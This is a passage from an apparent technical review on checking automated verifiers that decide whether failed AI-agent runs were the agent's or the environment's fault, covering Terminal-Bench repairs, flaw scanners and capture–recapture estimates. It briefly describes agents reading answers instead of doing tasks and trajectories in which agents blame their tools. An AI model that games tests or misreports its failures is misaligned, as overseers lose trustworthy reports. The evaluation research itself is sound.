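Time limits cause a similar dispute, because a reviewer could blame a timeout on slow work by the agent or on an unreasonably short limit. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, ran out of time. They also compared two *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness than with the other. Extending the limit to as much as 32 times its normal length closed most of that gap. It makes sense to blame the limit if a known correct solution barely fits within it, and the agent if there was ample time.

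Whether a missing tool counts as the agent's failure depends on whether the agent includes its tools. Ma and colleagues studied a system whose browsing component couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. The language model had no control over these limitations, but the system's developers added the missing functions, and three runs that earlier repair attempts hadn't fixed became solvable. A team comparing models might excuse such failures, while a team evaluating the complete product should count them against the agent.

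### Tests that go beyond reading the record

If reading doesn't settle a case, the experts can test the claim. Five kinds of test are useful, and each has a limit:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Match the verifier's quotation to the log | Whether the quoted event is in the record | Whether the verifier understood it |
| Replay the call | How the site or tool responds now | How it responded during the run |
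| Run a reference solution | Whether at least one route to success works now | Whether it worked at the time, or whether other valid routes work |
| Compare other agents on the same task | That success was possible, if one of them succeeded | Why they failed, if all of them did |
| Repair the fault and rerun | Whether success becomes more likely without the fault | Whether the fault was the only cause |

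#### Matching quotations and replaying calls

A program can easily check whether the verifier's quotation appears in the record of each flagged run. This catches invented events but not misreadings. In the library case, the verifier could have quoted the 404 reply word for word and still labeled it an outage.

Replaying that case would mean requesting both addresses again. If the misspelt one returns 404 and the correct one opens the page, the diagnosis is fairly safe, since the page has probably not moved in the meantime. Replay is less reliable for temporary outages. If the log is full of 503 replies, a successful replay doesn't show that the site was up during the run. A failed replay can also mislead, because the page may have disappeared since the agent used it.

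It is best to save evidence during the run, including the time, full address and reply code of every request. The test software could also request the same page from a second computer whenever a request fails. Without such evidence, other runs may help. If four of them opened the same site within the same minute, a general outage is unlikely, though the site might still have blocked this agent. Zhu and colleagues recommend detecting interruptions as they happen and stopping the evaluation. They also advise freezing the test environment when a benchmark is released, which makes later replays much more informative.

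A reviewer can safely reopen a page, but should never replay a call that has real effects, such as making a purchase or sending an email. *From Evidence to Action* similarly bars its software from automatically retrying actions with consequences.

#### Running a reference solution

A reference solution is a known correct way to complete a task. If it stops working, the task or its environment has probably changed. Buchanan and colleagues use this test to detect *task drift*, their term for damage from outside changes such as new package versions. Running the reference solution doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the task. By contrast, when they had three inexpensive language models look for defects in the tasks, the models agreed poorly about drift, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.41.

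A reference solution can fail because of the auditor's own setup rather than a fault in the benchmark. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Of these, 22 failed, 10 gave no result, and one task's environment wouldn't build. The researchers called these *staging failures* and excluded all 33 tasks instead of counting them as defects.

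#### Comparing other agents

Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that seem easy but that every agent fails, since these may be impossible. Buchanan and colleagues' results, averaged over all the agents they tested, show that this works only some of the time:

| Terminal-Bench task | Pass rate before repair | Pass rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| install-windows-3.11 | 0.0% | 23.3% |
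| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| train-fasttext | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| fix-git | 98.3% | 95.0% |

No agent passed the first two tasks until the researchers repaired them, which fits the pattern. But a few runs passed polyglot-c-py while it was still rejecting most valid solutions. Agents nearly always failed train-fasttext even after its repair, and nearly every run passed fix-git despite its defect. A low pass rate is a good reason to inspect a task, but it doesn't show whether the task is faulty or just difficult.

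#### Repairing the fault and rerunning

The most direct test is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the agent succeeds. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies this test by replacing one step in a failed run and rerunning everything after it. It attributes the failure to that step if at least one of several replacements leads to success.

This rule too easily confirms a useless repair when an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose an agent completes a task 20% of the time without any repair. In three reruns with a useless repair, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Ma and colleagues instead require success in at least two of three reruns, which lowers the chance of a false confirmation to about 10%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates how much a change shifts the whole distribution of outcomes and gives a confidence interval. For a single case, the team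 could run the task ten times with the repair and ten times without it. Eight successes with the repair and two without would be hard to explain by chance.

A successful repair doesn't identify a single cause. Ma and colleagues found that several changes could each fix the same failed run. If a CAPTCHA blocks the agent and another site has the answer, either removing the CAPTCHA or telling the agent about the other site may lead to success. The codebook has to specify whether the CAPTCHA or the agent's failure to use the other site counts as the cause.

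A failed rerun is also hard to interpret, because the run may have had a second fault or the agent may not have carried out the repair. Ma and colleagues therefore call a diagnosis "refuted" only if the agent followed the changed instruction in at least two of three reruns and still made little progress. In the train example, the agent opened the file again as instructed and still failed. Of the 234 diagnoses they tested across three sets of tasks, they confirmed 49, partly confirmed 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 (53%) were inconclusive.

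These tests also need more than a log of messages, because restarting a run in the middle means restoring the agent's memory, its browsing history and the state of its tools. Ma and colleagues couldn't use other researchers' published failure logs, so they had to collect new runs, saving the state at each step. The team with 1,000 failed runs would have to save this information from the start.

### Seventy suspected defects in Veritas

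Zhang and colleagues illustrate how inconclusive tests affect a result. They had a language model look for defects in the scoring programs of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The model's reports label errors in scoring code rather than in agent runs, but checking them raises the same problems.

| Stage | Reports remaining |
|---|---|
| The model reported a suspected defect | 723 |
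| The report cited code that exists | 715 |
| The report survived a second model's attempt to refute it | 158 |
| The researchers tested it by running the scoring program | 70 |
| The test confirmed the defect | 36 |

Almost 99% of the reports cited real code, but only 22% passed the second model's review. Most of the rejected reports had mistaken an intended feature for a defect or exaggerated a defect's importance. Only 4% had invented numbers or misread the code. The second model treated any doubt as a refutation, so it probably rejected some real defects too.

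To test each report, the researchers first checked whether the task's reference solution earned full marks on their computers. They then submitted a solution that the scoring program would score incorrectly if the report was correct. One program, for example, gave full marks to work that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". Of the 70 reports, the tests confirmed 36 and refuted 2. One test failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not earn full marks.

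The share of correct reports depends almost entirely on the 32 without a clear answer:

| Treatment of the 32 unresolved reports | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 36/38 = 95% |
| Count them all as wrong | 36/70 = 51% |
| Count half of them as correct | 52/70 = 74% |
| Count them all as correct | 68/70 = 97% |

Leaving out the unresolved reports is reasonable if their reference solutions failed for unrelated reasons, such as a missing software package. But the solutions might also have failed because the scoring program is defective, in which case the unresolved reports would be more likely than average to be correct. If we don't know why each solution failed, the safest summary is a range of 51% to 97%.

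Even this precision range applies only to reports that survived the second model's review and that the researchers could turn into a test, not to all 723. The number of faulty tasks is uncertain for the same reason. Tests confirmed at least one defect in 27 of the 82 tasks, but counting untested reports that survived the review raises this to 62.

As a control, the researchers gave the first model one scoring program they had written to be correct and another with a deliberate defect. The model reported no defects in the correct program and found the one in the other. Two programs are too few to estimate an error rate, but this kind of control is quick and would reveal a model that reports defects in every program.

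### What changed after repairs to Terminal-Bench

Buchanan and colleagues tested the effect of repairs on a whole benchmark. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 28 were defective. Sixteen had a mismatch between the instructions and the scoring tests, 12 had drifted, and 8 had an environment problem such as too little memory. The counts overlap because eight tasks had two kinds of defect.

Language models helped find the defects, but the benchmark's maintainers reviewed each proposed repair. The models' reports had 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall against the final list of repaired tasks. These figures don't measure independent discovery, because the reports had helped produce the list.

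The researchers then ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both the old and the repaired versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. No agent moved by more than three places, and the *Spearman correlation* between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means the order is identical. A team using the faulty benchmark might therefore still choose the same agent as the best of several, but it would get a noticeably different estimate of the share of the work an agent can do.

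The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that they would rarely solve anyway. Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Some of the falls are small enough to be due to chance. The largest, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on a typesetting task called overfull-hbox. Before the repair, a broken environment had left the scoring program without the information it needed, so it accepted wrong answers.

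Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates. In all five, the tests didn't match the instructions, so the scoring program often rejected valid solutions from the agents. Someone who read only the failure labels might have blamed the agents or looked for a tool failure that hadn't happened.

One of the five, caffe-cifar-10, rose from 5.0% to 69.2% after the researchers changed its instructions, environment, tests, time limit, memory and number of processors. The improvement is strong evidence that something outside the agents' control had been causing failures, but it doesn't show which of the six changes mattered. Finding out would require making the changes one at a time and rerunning the task after each.

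## How accurately verifiers blame the environment

Few studies have tested enough "environment failure" labels to show how often a verifier's labels are right. In the most detailed one, Mohl and colleagues found that a scanner running on GPT-5.4 caught most real tool failures, but about five in six of its flags were false.

### The scanner study

Mohl and colleagues looked for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks for AI agents:

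- **Ground-truth access:** the agent can find the answer without doing the task, for example in a results file.
- **Tool failure:** a tool or outside service that the task requires doesn't work.
- **Guessing vulnerability:** there are so few plausible answers that an agent can succeed by guessing.
- **Answer-format ambiguity:** the task doesn't specify the form of the answer, so the scoring program may reject a correct one.

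For each flaw they wrote a *scanner*, a prompt that tells a language model to read a trajectory and grade the flaw's severity. They ran every scanner on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human reviewers used the same scale:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of the flaw |
| 1 | Ambiguous signs of the flaw |
| 2 | A clear flaw that doesn't appear to affect the validity of the result |
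| 3 | A clear flaw that changes whether the agent passes or fails |

Grades 2 and 3 count as positive. For tool failure, grade 2 covers cases where a tool broke but the agent worked around it. The study's "tool failures" therefore include incidental faults, which the team with 1,000 failed runs would not count as environment failures.

The researchers developed the scanners on one set of trajectories, then froze the scanners' prompts and tested them on trajectories from new tasks. Clear flaws were rare in the development set, so the researchers created artificial ones, for example by making a tool return a server error or by removing a tool listed in the prompt. For each flaw, they aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged trajectories from each test benchmark. For tool failure, the test set had 895 trajectories from five benchmarks, and reviewers graded 167 of them.

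The results below cover the whole test set, after the researchers corrected for the uneven sampling:

| Flaw | Scanner model | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth access | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% |
| Answer-format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 37% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 31% |
| Guessing vulnerability | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 62% |
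| | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 69% |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 16% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 12% |

Today's scanners may well do better, because the researchers did not try to get the best possible performance from either model and both companies have since released stronger ones.

### Nine real tool failures and 46 false alarms

Reviewers read 55 trajectories that the GPT-5.4 scanner had flagged for tool failure. They confirmed 9 and rejected 46. Among 112 unflagged trajectories, they found one failure. The scanner therefore caught 9 of the 10 failures in this sample, but its estimated recall for the whole test set is only 74%. Reviewers read a smaller share of the unflagged trajectories, so the one missed failure counts for about as much in the estimate as three of the failures the scanner caught.

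With only ten failures, the 95% interval for recall runs from 42% to 100%, so the scanner might miss more than half of all tool failures or hardly any. The interval for precision is 7% to 27%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most of the flags were false.

Sonnet 4.6 caught only 2 of the 10 failures, and the interval for its recall is 0% to 46%. It also flagged 8% of the trajectories that had no tool failure, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. GPT-5.4 also caught both of these failures, so using the two scanners together found no more failures in the sample than GPT-5.4 alone and added six false alarms.

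GPT-5.4's scanner could still help an engineer look for broken tools. About one in six of the flagged trajectories that people read had a real failure, compared with one in 112 of the unflagged ones. But its flags are a poor basis for a published failure rate. Its figures imply that it flagged about 13% of trajectories when only about 3% contained a tool failure. (Sonnet 4.6's figures imply a true rate nearer 6%, which shows how uncertain an estimate based on ten failures is.)

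The guessing scanner looks far better, with a precision of 62% on GPT-5.4, although its specificity was slightly lower. The main reason is prevalence. About 20% of the trajectories in the guessing test had the flaw. If tool failures had been equally common, the precision of the tool-failure scanner would have been

0.74 × 0.20 / (0.74 × 0.20 + 0.11 × 0.80) = 0.148 / 0.236 ≈ 63%

The tool-failure scanner raised false alarms on about 11% of sound trajectories, a slightly smaller share than the guessing scanner, but there were far fewer real failures for it to find.

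Guessing vulnerability is probably also easier to recognise from the record alone. If a task asks for the colour of a line in a graph, any reader can see that few answers are plausible. But deciding whether a failed command means a tool is broken often requires knowing what the benchmark's designers intended.

### Commands that fail by design

An agent's commands often fail during ordinary work. An agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, or runs a program before installing a package it needs, then reads the error message and takes another approach. A scanner has to distinguish these errors from the few caused by a broken tool.

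In CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research, some Python packages are deliberately missing because setting up the software is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often labelled the resulting errors as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 identified them as intended. GPT-5.4 made this mistake even though the scanners' prompt included a general rule that missing packages and "command not found" messages were not tool failures. A description of each benchmark's intended obstacles might have worked better.

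GPT-5.4's flags had some basis, however. Setup problems were by far the most common reason for failure on CORE-Bench's medium-difficulty tasks, which makes the benchmark less useful for measuring how well agents reproduce research. They also obscured other technical problems, such as command timeouts and failed calls to an outside image-reading service.

Scanners for other flaws had the same problem. In CVE-Bench, agents try to exploit security holes in web applications, which involves looking for hidden information. The ground-truth scanners flagged almost every CVE-Bench trajectory as a possible leak.

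Some of the 46 false alarms may also come from different instructions. The reviewers were told to give grade 1 to rare failures whose effect on the outcome was unclear, while the scanners were told that a single connection error or timeout was enough for grade 2. If a tool timed out once and then worked normally, a reviewer could correctly give it a 1 and the scanner a 2, and the study would record a false alarm. Finding out how many of the 46 were real errors of judgement would require regrading them under a single definition.

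### Reviewers who could see the scanner's output

The reviewers of the development set couldn't see the scanners' results, but the reviewers of the test set could. The test set therefore probably makes the scanners look better than they are. Reviewers who defer to the scanners will accept some false flags, which raises measured precision, and overlook some missed failures, which raises recall.

Estimated recall can be too high even if nobody defers to the scanner. A flag directs the reviewer to a suspicious step, so reviewers are more likely to find the failures that the scanner caught than the ones it missed. If they overlooked one failure among the 112 unflagged trajectories, and it carried the same weight as the one they found there, GPT-5.4's true recall would be about 59% rather than 74%. Sonnet 4.6's recall is less exposed to this problem because GPT-5.4 had flagged seven of the eight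 failures that Sonnet 4.6 missed.

The reviewers rejected 46 of GPT-5.4's 55 flags, so they didn't accept flags automatically. They may have rejected some correct flags, because long trajectories full of code are hard to read.

On the development set, where reviewers couldn't see the scanners' output, GPT-5.4's tool-failure scanner had 70% recall and 10% precision. Both figures are lower than the test results, which is slightly surprising because scanners usually do better on the cases used to develop them. The difference could be due to the scanner's output influencing reviewers on the test set, or to the different mix of benchmarks.

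### AutoTriage and the tendency to excuse the agent

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang report much higher agreement with people. Their system, AutoTriage, examines failed coding runs and decides whether the agent or the task was at fault. They count ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments together as task defects, so the results don't show how well the system recognises environment failures in particular.

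The researchers tested three models with three levels of access, making nine configurations. In *text-only* mode, the model had only written material. In *read-only* mode, it was an agent that could inspect things but not change them. In the *full sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment, it could also execute code and run the tests. GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox did best, agreeing with human annotators at a kappa of 0.833. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.929.

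The abstract of *Verifying the Verifiers* exists in three versions, and two of them give these figures. The third gives human agreement as above 0.84 for 158 cases from two benchmarks, and says AutoTriage reached 90% of human agreement. The figures are consistent if 0.929 applies to the software engineering benchmark and 0.84 is a lower bound for both benchmarks, since 0.833/0.929 is 90%. Dividing 0.833 by 0.84 would give 99%, so the 90% clearly wasn't calculated that way.

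"90% of human agreement" is a ratio of two kappas, not the share of the system's labels that were right. The 0.833 is also the highest of nine results. If the researchers chose the best configuration using the same cases, it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

Access to the sandbox helped some models more than others. Being able to run a test helps only if the model chooses the right test and interprets the result correctly.

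The weaker models also erred in a consistent direction. They blamed the task for many failures that the agent had caused, and built plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the root cause. This is possibly because much of a trajectory is the agent's own account of events, in which it may blame the tools. The bias is especially harmful in training, where it can excuse an agent's mistakes.

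Kappa doesn't reveal this kind of bias. Suppose experts find 20 task defects among 100 failed runs and compare two verifiers:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Task defects it missed | 5 | 0 |
| Agent errors it blamed on the task | 5 | 10 |
| Task defects it reported | 20 | 30 |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Verifier B overstates the number of task defects by half but has the higher kappa. An audit should therefore report separately how often a verifier blames the environment for agent errors and how often it blames the agent for environment failures. Agent errors usually outnumber environment failures, so mislabeling even a small fraction of agent errors can considerably inflate the environment's share.

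### Defects that authors and experts confirmed

Other researchers have checked automated reports against defects that benchmark authors or outside experts acknowledge. Tu and colleagues did this with BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and environment settings and asks it to find inconsistencies.

In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. For example, one task's instructions named a different data file from the one used in the reference solution. Claude Opus 4.6 alone found 10 of the 12. This doesn't establish a recall of 83% because, as the researchers note, the list contains only defects that their own audits found.

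BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allowed a fairer test because outside experts had revised its tasks without using BenchGuard. Five models together matched 20 of the experts' 24 issues exactly, while the best single model, again Opus 4.6, matched 13. However, the five models produced a total of 383 findings to read, compared with 66 from Opus 4.6 alone.

None of the 12 confirmed defects or 24 expert issues belongs to BenchGuard's environment category, and none of the 383 findings on BIXBench has an environment label. These results are good evidence that language models can find unclear instructions and faulty solutions, but they don't show whether the models are right when they blame the environment.

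On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild computer programs, 88 of BenchGuard's 114 likely findings concerned the environment or its configuration. The maintainers confirmed some of the findings and were still examining the rest, so the precision of the environment labels is unknown.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to 168 benchmarks. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, is an agent that can search a benchmark's files and run commands. It reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. Three checks give some idea of its accuracy:

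| Check | Exact matches | Including partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks | 73% confirmed | 91% confirmed |
| Manual review of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified | 92% confirmed | 96% confirmed |
| 21 issues that Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers had fixed | 14 found (67%) | 17 found (81%) |

The two manual reviews estimate precision. For exact matches, the 95% intervals are roughly 60% to 84% in the review of 56 findings and 74% to 99% in the review of 25. The system flagged 25.7% of tasks, but the share that are actually faulty could be lower if many flags are false, or higher if the system missed many defects.

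The Terminal-Bench check, which estimates recall, is the strongest of the three because the maintainers made their fixes without seeing the system's findings. But the researchers excluded four of the 22 repaired tasks because the fixes concerned computing resources or reference solutions. Too little memory is a typical environment fault, so the recall estimate may leave out some of the most relevant cases.

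Confirming only selected findings can leave precision almost entirely unknown. Suppose a system reports 100 defects, and the researchers send the 15 most convincing to the benchmark's authors, who confirm 12. Overall precision could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on how many of the 85 unchecked reports are real defects. Recall and specificity also remain unknown, as they do whenever only flagged cases are checked.

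### Why the results differ

The studies define faults differently. Auto Benchmark Audit reports an environment defect when the environment conflicts with the instructions, such as when the instructions require Git but it isn't installed. In CORE-Bench, missing software is part of the challenge. The same error message can therefore indicate a defect in one benchmark and an intended difficulty in another.

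Two models using the same categories can assign blame differently. Dong and colleagues found that their two model judges gave different verdicts or categories for 74 of the 150 recorded failures.

Agreement can be much higher when the range of possible causes is narrower. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined failures caused by skills, the packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. An automated system matched the human auditors' broad category in 117 of 125 cases and their exact subcategory in 111. Some of the remaining errors involved confusion between an unsuitable environment and a file in the wrong location, as in the library example.

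Verifiers also have different evidence. Mohl and colleagues' scanners had the trajectory and some supporting information but couldn't run anything, while AutoTriage could test its explanations in a sandbox. Wang and colleagues compared audits of task files alone with audits that also used trajectories. Only about half of the major issues found with trajectories were also reported as major without them. Changes in the environment over time were visible only in the trajectories.

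More evidence doesn't always help a verifier. When Tu and colleagues added the agents' full programs to their ScienceAgentBench audits, four of the five models found more of the confirmed defects. On BIXBench they could add only short summaries of what the agents had done. Two models then matched more of the experts' issues exactly, two matched fewer, and one was unchanged. Summaries may leave out details the verifier needs, or mislead it.

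Much of the remaining difference may be due to how common environment faults were in each study. Mohl and colleagues scanned successful runs as well as failed ones, so tool failures were rare. AutoTriage examined only failures, among which task defects are probably more common. The 1,000 failed runs in the running example are more like AutoTriage's sample.

Suppose 100 of those 1,000 runs were true environment failures, and the team's verifier had the same recall and specificity as GPT-5.4's tool-failure scanner. It would flag 74 real environment failures and 99 agent errors, for a precision of 43%. The team would report an environment share of 17% instead of 10%. The result could easily be worse, because failed runs probably contain more error messages than successful ones. At the scanner's development-set specificity of 74%, the verifier would wrongly flag 234 agent errors, and precision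 would fall to 24%.

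## Finding the errors a verifier missed

False alarms are fairly easy to count because each flag shows the reviewer where to look and what to look for, but missed errors have no flag. In the running example, the missed environment failures are among the 800 runs labelled "agent error", and reviewers have to work out from scratch why each run failed.

Missed errors are even harder to count when a verifier searches long documents. The team with 1,000 failed runs can list its unflagged cases, but a scientific paper has thousands of places where an error could be, and nobody has a list of the errors the verifier missed. Auditors can choose among four methods, each relying on a different assumption.

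| Method | Assumption behind the recall estimate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample of unflagged cases | Reviewers recognise the errors in the cases they read | Reviewers overlook some errors, so recall looks too high |
| Plant known errors | The verifier finds planted errors as often as natural ones | Planted errors are easier, harder or of a different kind |
| Add a second verifier | The two verifiers miss errors independently | Both miss the same errors, so recall looks too high |
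| Repeat the same verifier | Each miss is bad luck that another run could put right | The verifier misses the same errors every time, so recall looks too high |

### Reading unflagged cases

A random sample needs the weakest assumption, but it takes a lot of reading when errors are rare. In the running example, the recall of 65% (from 4 environment failures in 50 unflagged runs) is right only if the experts recognise every environment failure they read. If they recognise only 80%, the verifier missed about 80 failures instead of 64, and recall falls to 60%. The team can test for this by secretly adding a few runs with known environment failures to the experts' reading and leaving those runs out of the totals.

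For a checker of scientific papers, the equivalent would be to have experts examine randomly chosen pages in full, which is slow. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking dense proofs line by line can take a reviewer days. The time required is probably why many studies of paper checkers plant errors instead.

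### Planting known errors

In the 1970s, software engineers added bugs to programs to see how many their testers would find. Auditors can test a verifier the same way. They insert errors into sound material, record where they put them, and count how many the verifier reports. They should also run the verifier on the unaltered material, in case it flags the same places anyway.

Measured recall depends heavily on which errors the auditors plant. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors of four types in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 79.5% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, but only 18.2% of the errors in describing cited work. Its overall recall was 61.3%, with the four types about equally common. If citation errors made up half of all natural errors and the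 other three types shared the rest equally, its recall would be about 47%.

Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plant errors in papers from eight fields, and the best system found 71.6% of them. The researchers checked 40 by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous. If the system missed all the invalid and ambiguous ones, its recall on valid errors would be about 87%. The researchers also warn that models may find it easier to spot errors that another model wrote, which would inflate the measured recall.

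The team with 1,000 failed runs could plant environment failures by switching off a page while the agent works, or by making a search return an empty list. Rerunning the agent with a fault is better than editing an old log, because the agent reacts to the fault and leaves a realistic record. Counting these runs with the original 1,000 would inflate the share of environment failures, so the team would need to keep them separate.

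### The GPT-5 paper checker

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables. GPT-5 first lists suspected mistakes, then a second pass is meant to remove false alarms. Across 2,500 papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

The researchers measured precision and recall on different material. For precision, they examined all 316 possible mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 of the papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). For recall, they took five papers that team members had co-written, made three copies of each, and planted six mistakes in each copy. The checker found an average of 60% of these 90 mistakes over three runs.

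The 60 papers were a random sample from the approximately 27% of the 2,500 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. The study has no data on whether flags in the other 73% were more or less precise.

The reviewers were also the study's authors. In their published remarks they respond directly to the checker's explanations, so the review was apparently not blind, and they could have confirmed a false flag because its explanation was convincing. But some of the confirmations are hard to dispute. For example, the checker flagged the proof of a theorem that a certain method always gives different graphs different representations. The reviewer then constructed two different graphs with the same representation, which shows that the theorem itself is false.

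The recall figure is harder to apply to ordinary papers. Authors and peer reviewers have already missed the natural mistakes in published papers, so these may be harder to spot than planted ones. But many natural mistakes are trivial, such as a wrong equation number, and may have survived only because nobody looked for them. The planted mistakes ranged from simple miscalculations to errors in advanced mathematics, but the researchers had no way to match the mix of mistakes that occurs naturally.

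This uncertainty has a large effect on the estimated number of missed mistakes. If the checker's 263 correct flags were 60% of the natural mistakes in the 60 papers, there were about 438 in total and it missed about 175. It would have missed about 395 if its recall was 40%, and about 66 if it was 80%.

### One hundred errors in psychology papers

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

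The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, Litvak removed the disclosures about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and a statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had left any measures out, but no system flagged the omission. A verifier can check a false statement against the rest of the text, but detecting an omission requires information about what the text should contain.

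Environment failures can also be omissions. If a shop's search page leaves out a product, the log contains no error message, and the agent appears to have overlooked the product. A team that plants only server errors would not learn how often its verifier misses such omissions.

Litvak's 71% is a poor guide to recall on ordinary papers. The first set of planted errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak replaced it with a harder one, and the final scores partly reflect how hard the new errors were. The study also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct. Systems that made more comments generally found more errors, so some of the differences in recall may come from the number of comments each system made.

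### Using errors that people have already found

Corrections and retractions provide naturally occurring errors whose locations are known. Jayaram's team tested Google's tool on 29 errors in equations and proofs, from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. The full tool, which divides a paper into segments and examines each one in depth, found 89.7%. With only 29 errors, the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 36% to 74% for the single call and 73% to 98% for the full tool.

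These errors are more realistic than planted ones, but they aren't a random sample of natural errors, because someone had to notice each one and consider it serious enough to correct. Unnoticed errors may be harder to find. Researchers sometimes narrow the selection further. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) collected papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, then excluded errors that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code. This makes the test fairer, but the measured recall applies only to errors that are detectable from the manuscript.

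The team with 1,000 failed runs may have a similar source. If the operators of the test sites record outages, the team can check how many of the affected runs the verifier flagged.

### Estimating the total from two verifiers

A second verifier usually finds some errors that the first one missed. *Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*).

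Suppose experts have confirmed 60 errors that verifier A reported and 50 that verifier B reported, and 40 errors are on both lists.

1. Verifier A found 40 of B's 50 errors, or 80%.
2. If B's errors are typical of all errors, A found about 80% of all errors.
3. A's 60 errors are then 80% of the total, so the total is 60/0.8 = 75.
4. The lists contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so about 5 errors are on neither list.

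In general, if the verifiers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ real errors and have *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. *Chapman's formula* reduces the bias in small samples:

estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

The estimate in this example is 74.9. The interval formula in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of disease reports, gives a 95% interval of about 69 to 81.

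#### When both verifiers miss the same errors

Step 2 treats B's findings like a set of planted errors, and it fails if B mainly finds errors that are easy for A. Suppose there were really 100 errors, including 25 omissions that neither verifier could recognise. If A had an 80% chance of finding each of the other 75, and B independently had a two-thirds chance, they would still find 60 and 50 errors on average, with 40 in common.

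The estimated total would therefore still be 75. But A's true recall would be 60% instead of 80%, and the verifiers would have missed 30 errors instead of 5. The interval of 69 to 81 does not reflect this problem, because it accounts only for chance variation.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading models from different companies to judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller open models, so a weaker verifier may sometimes work better for this method.

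Evidence is mixed on whether choosing a model from a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found little difference between leading models from the same developer and those from different developers. Both found that more accurate models shared more errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues knew the true number of planted errors, so their study shows how large the bias can be. Their own system, which retrieves and reads cited papers, found 125 of the 177 errors in the astrophysics papers. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found 108. The correlation between the two systems' findings was fairly low, at 0.27, which implies that both found about 87 of the same errors. Capture–recapture would estimate a total of about 155 errors, with 9 missed by both systems, but the actual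 number missed by both was about 31.

Error lists from two verifiers can't show whether the verifiers are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources. A third verifier can reveal that the other two overlap more than expected, but it won't reveal a type of error that all three miss.

#### When false alarms get into the lists

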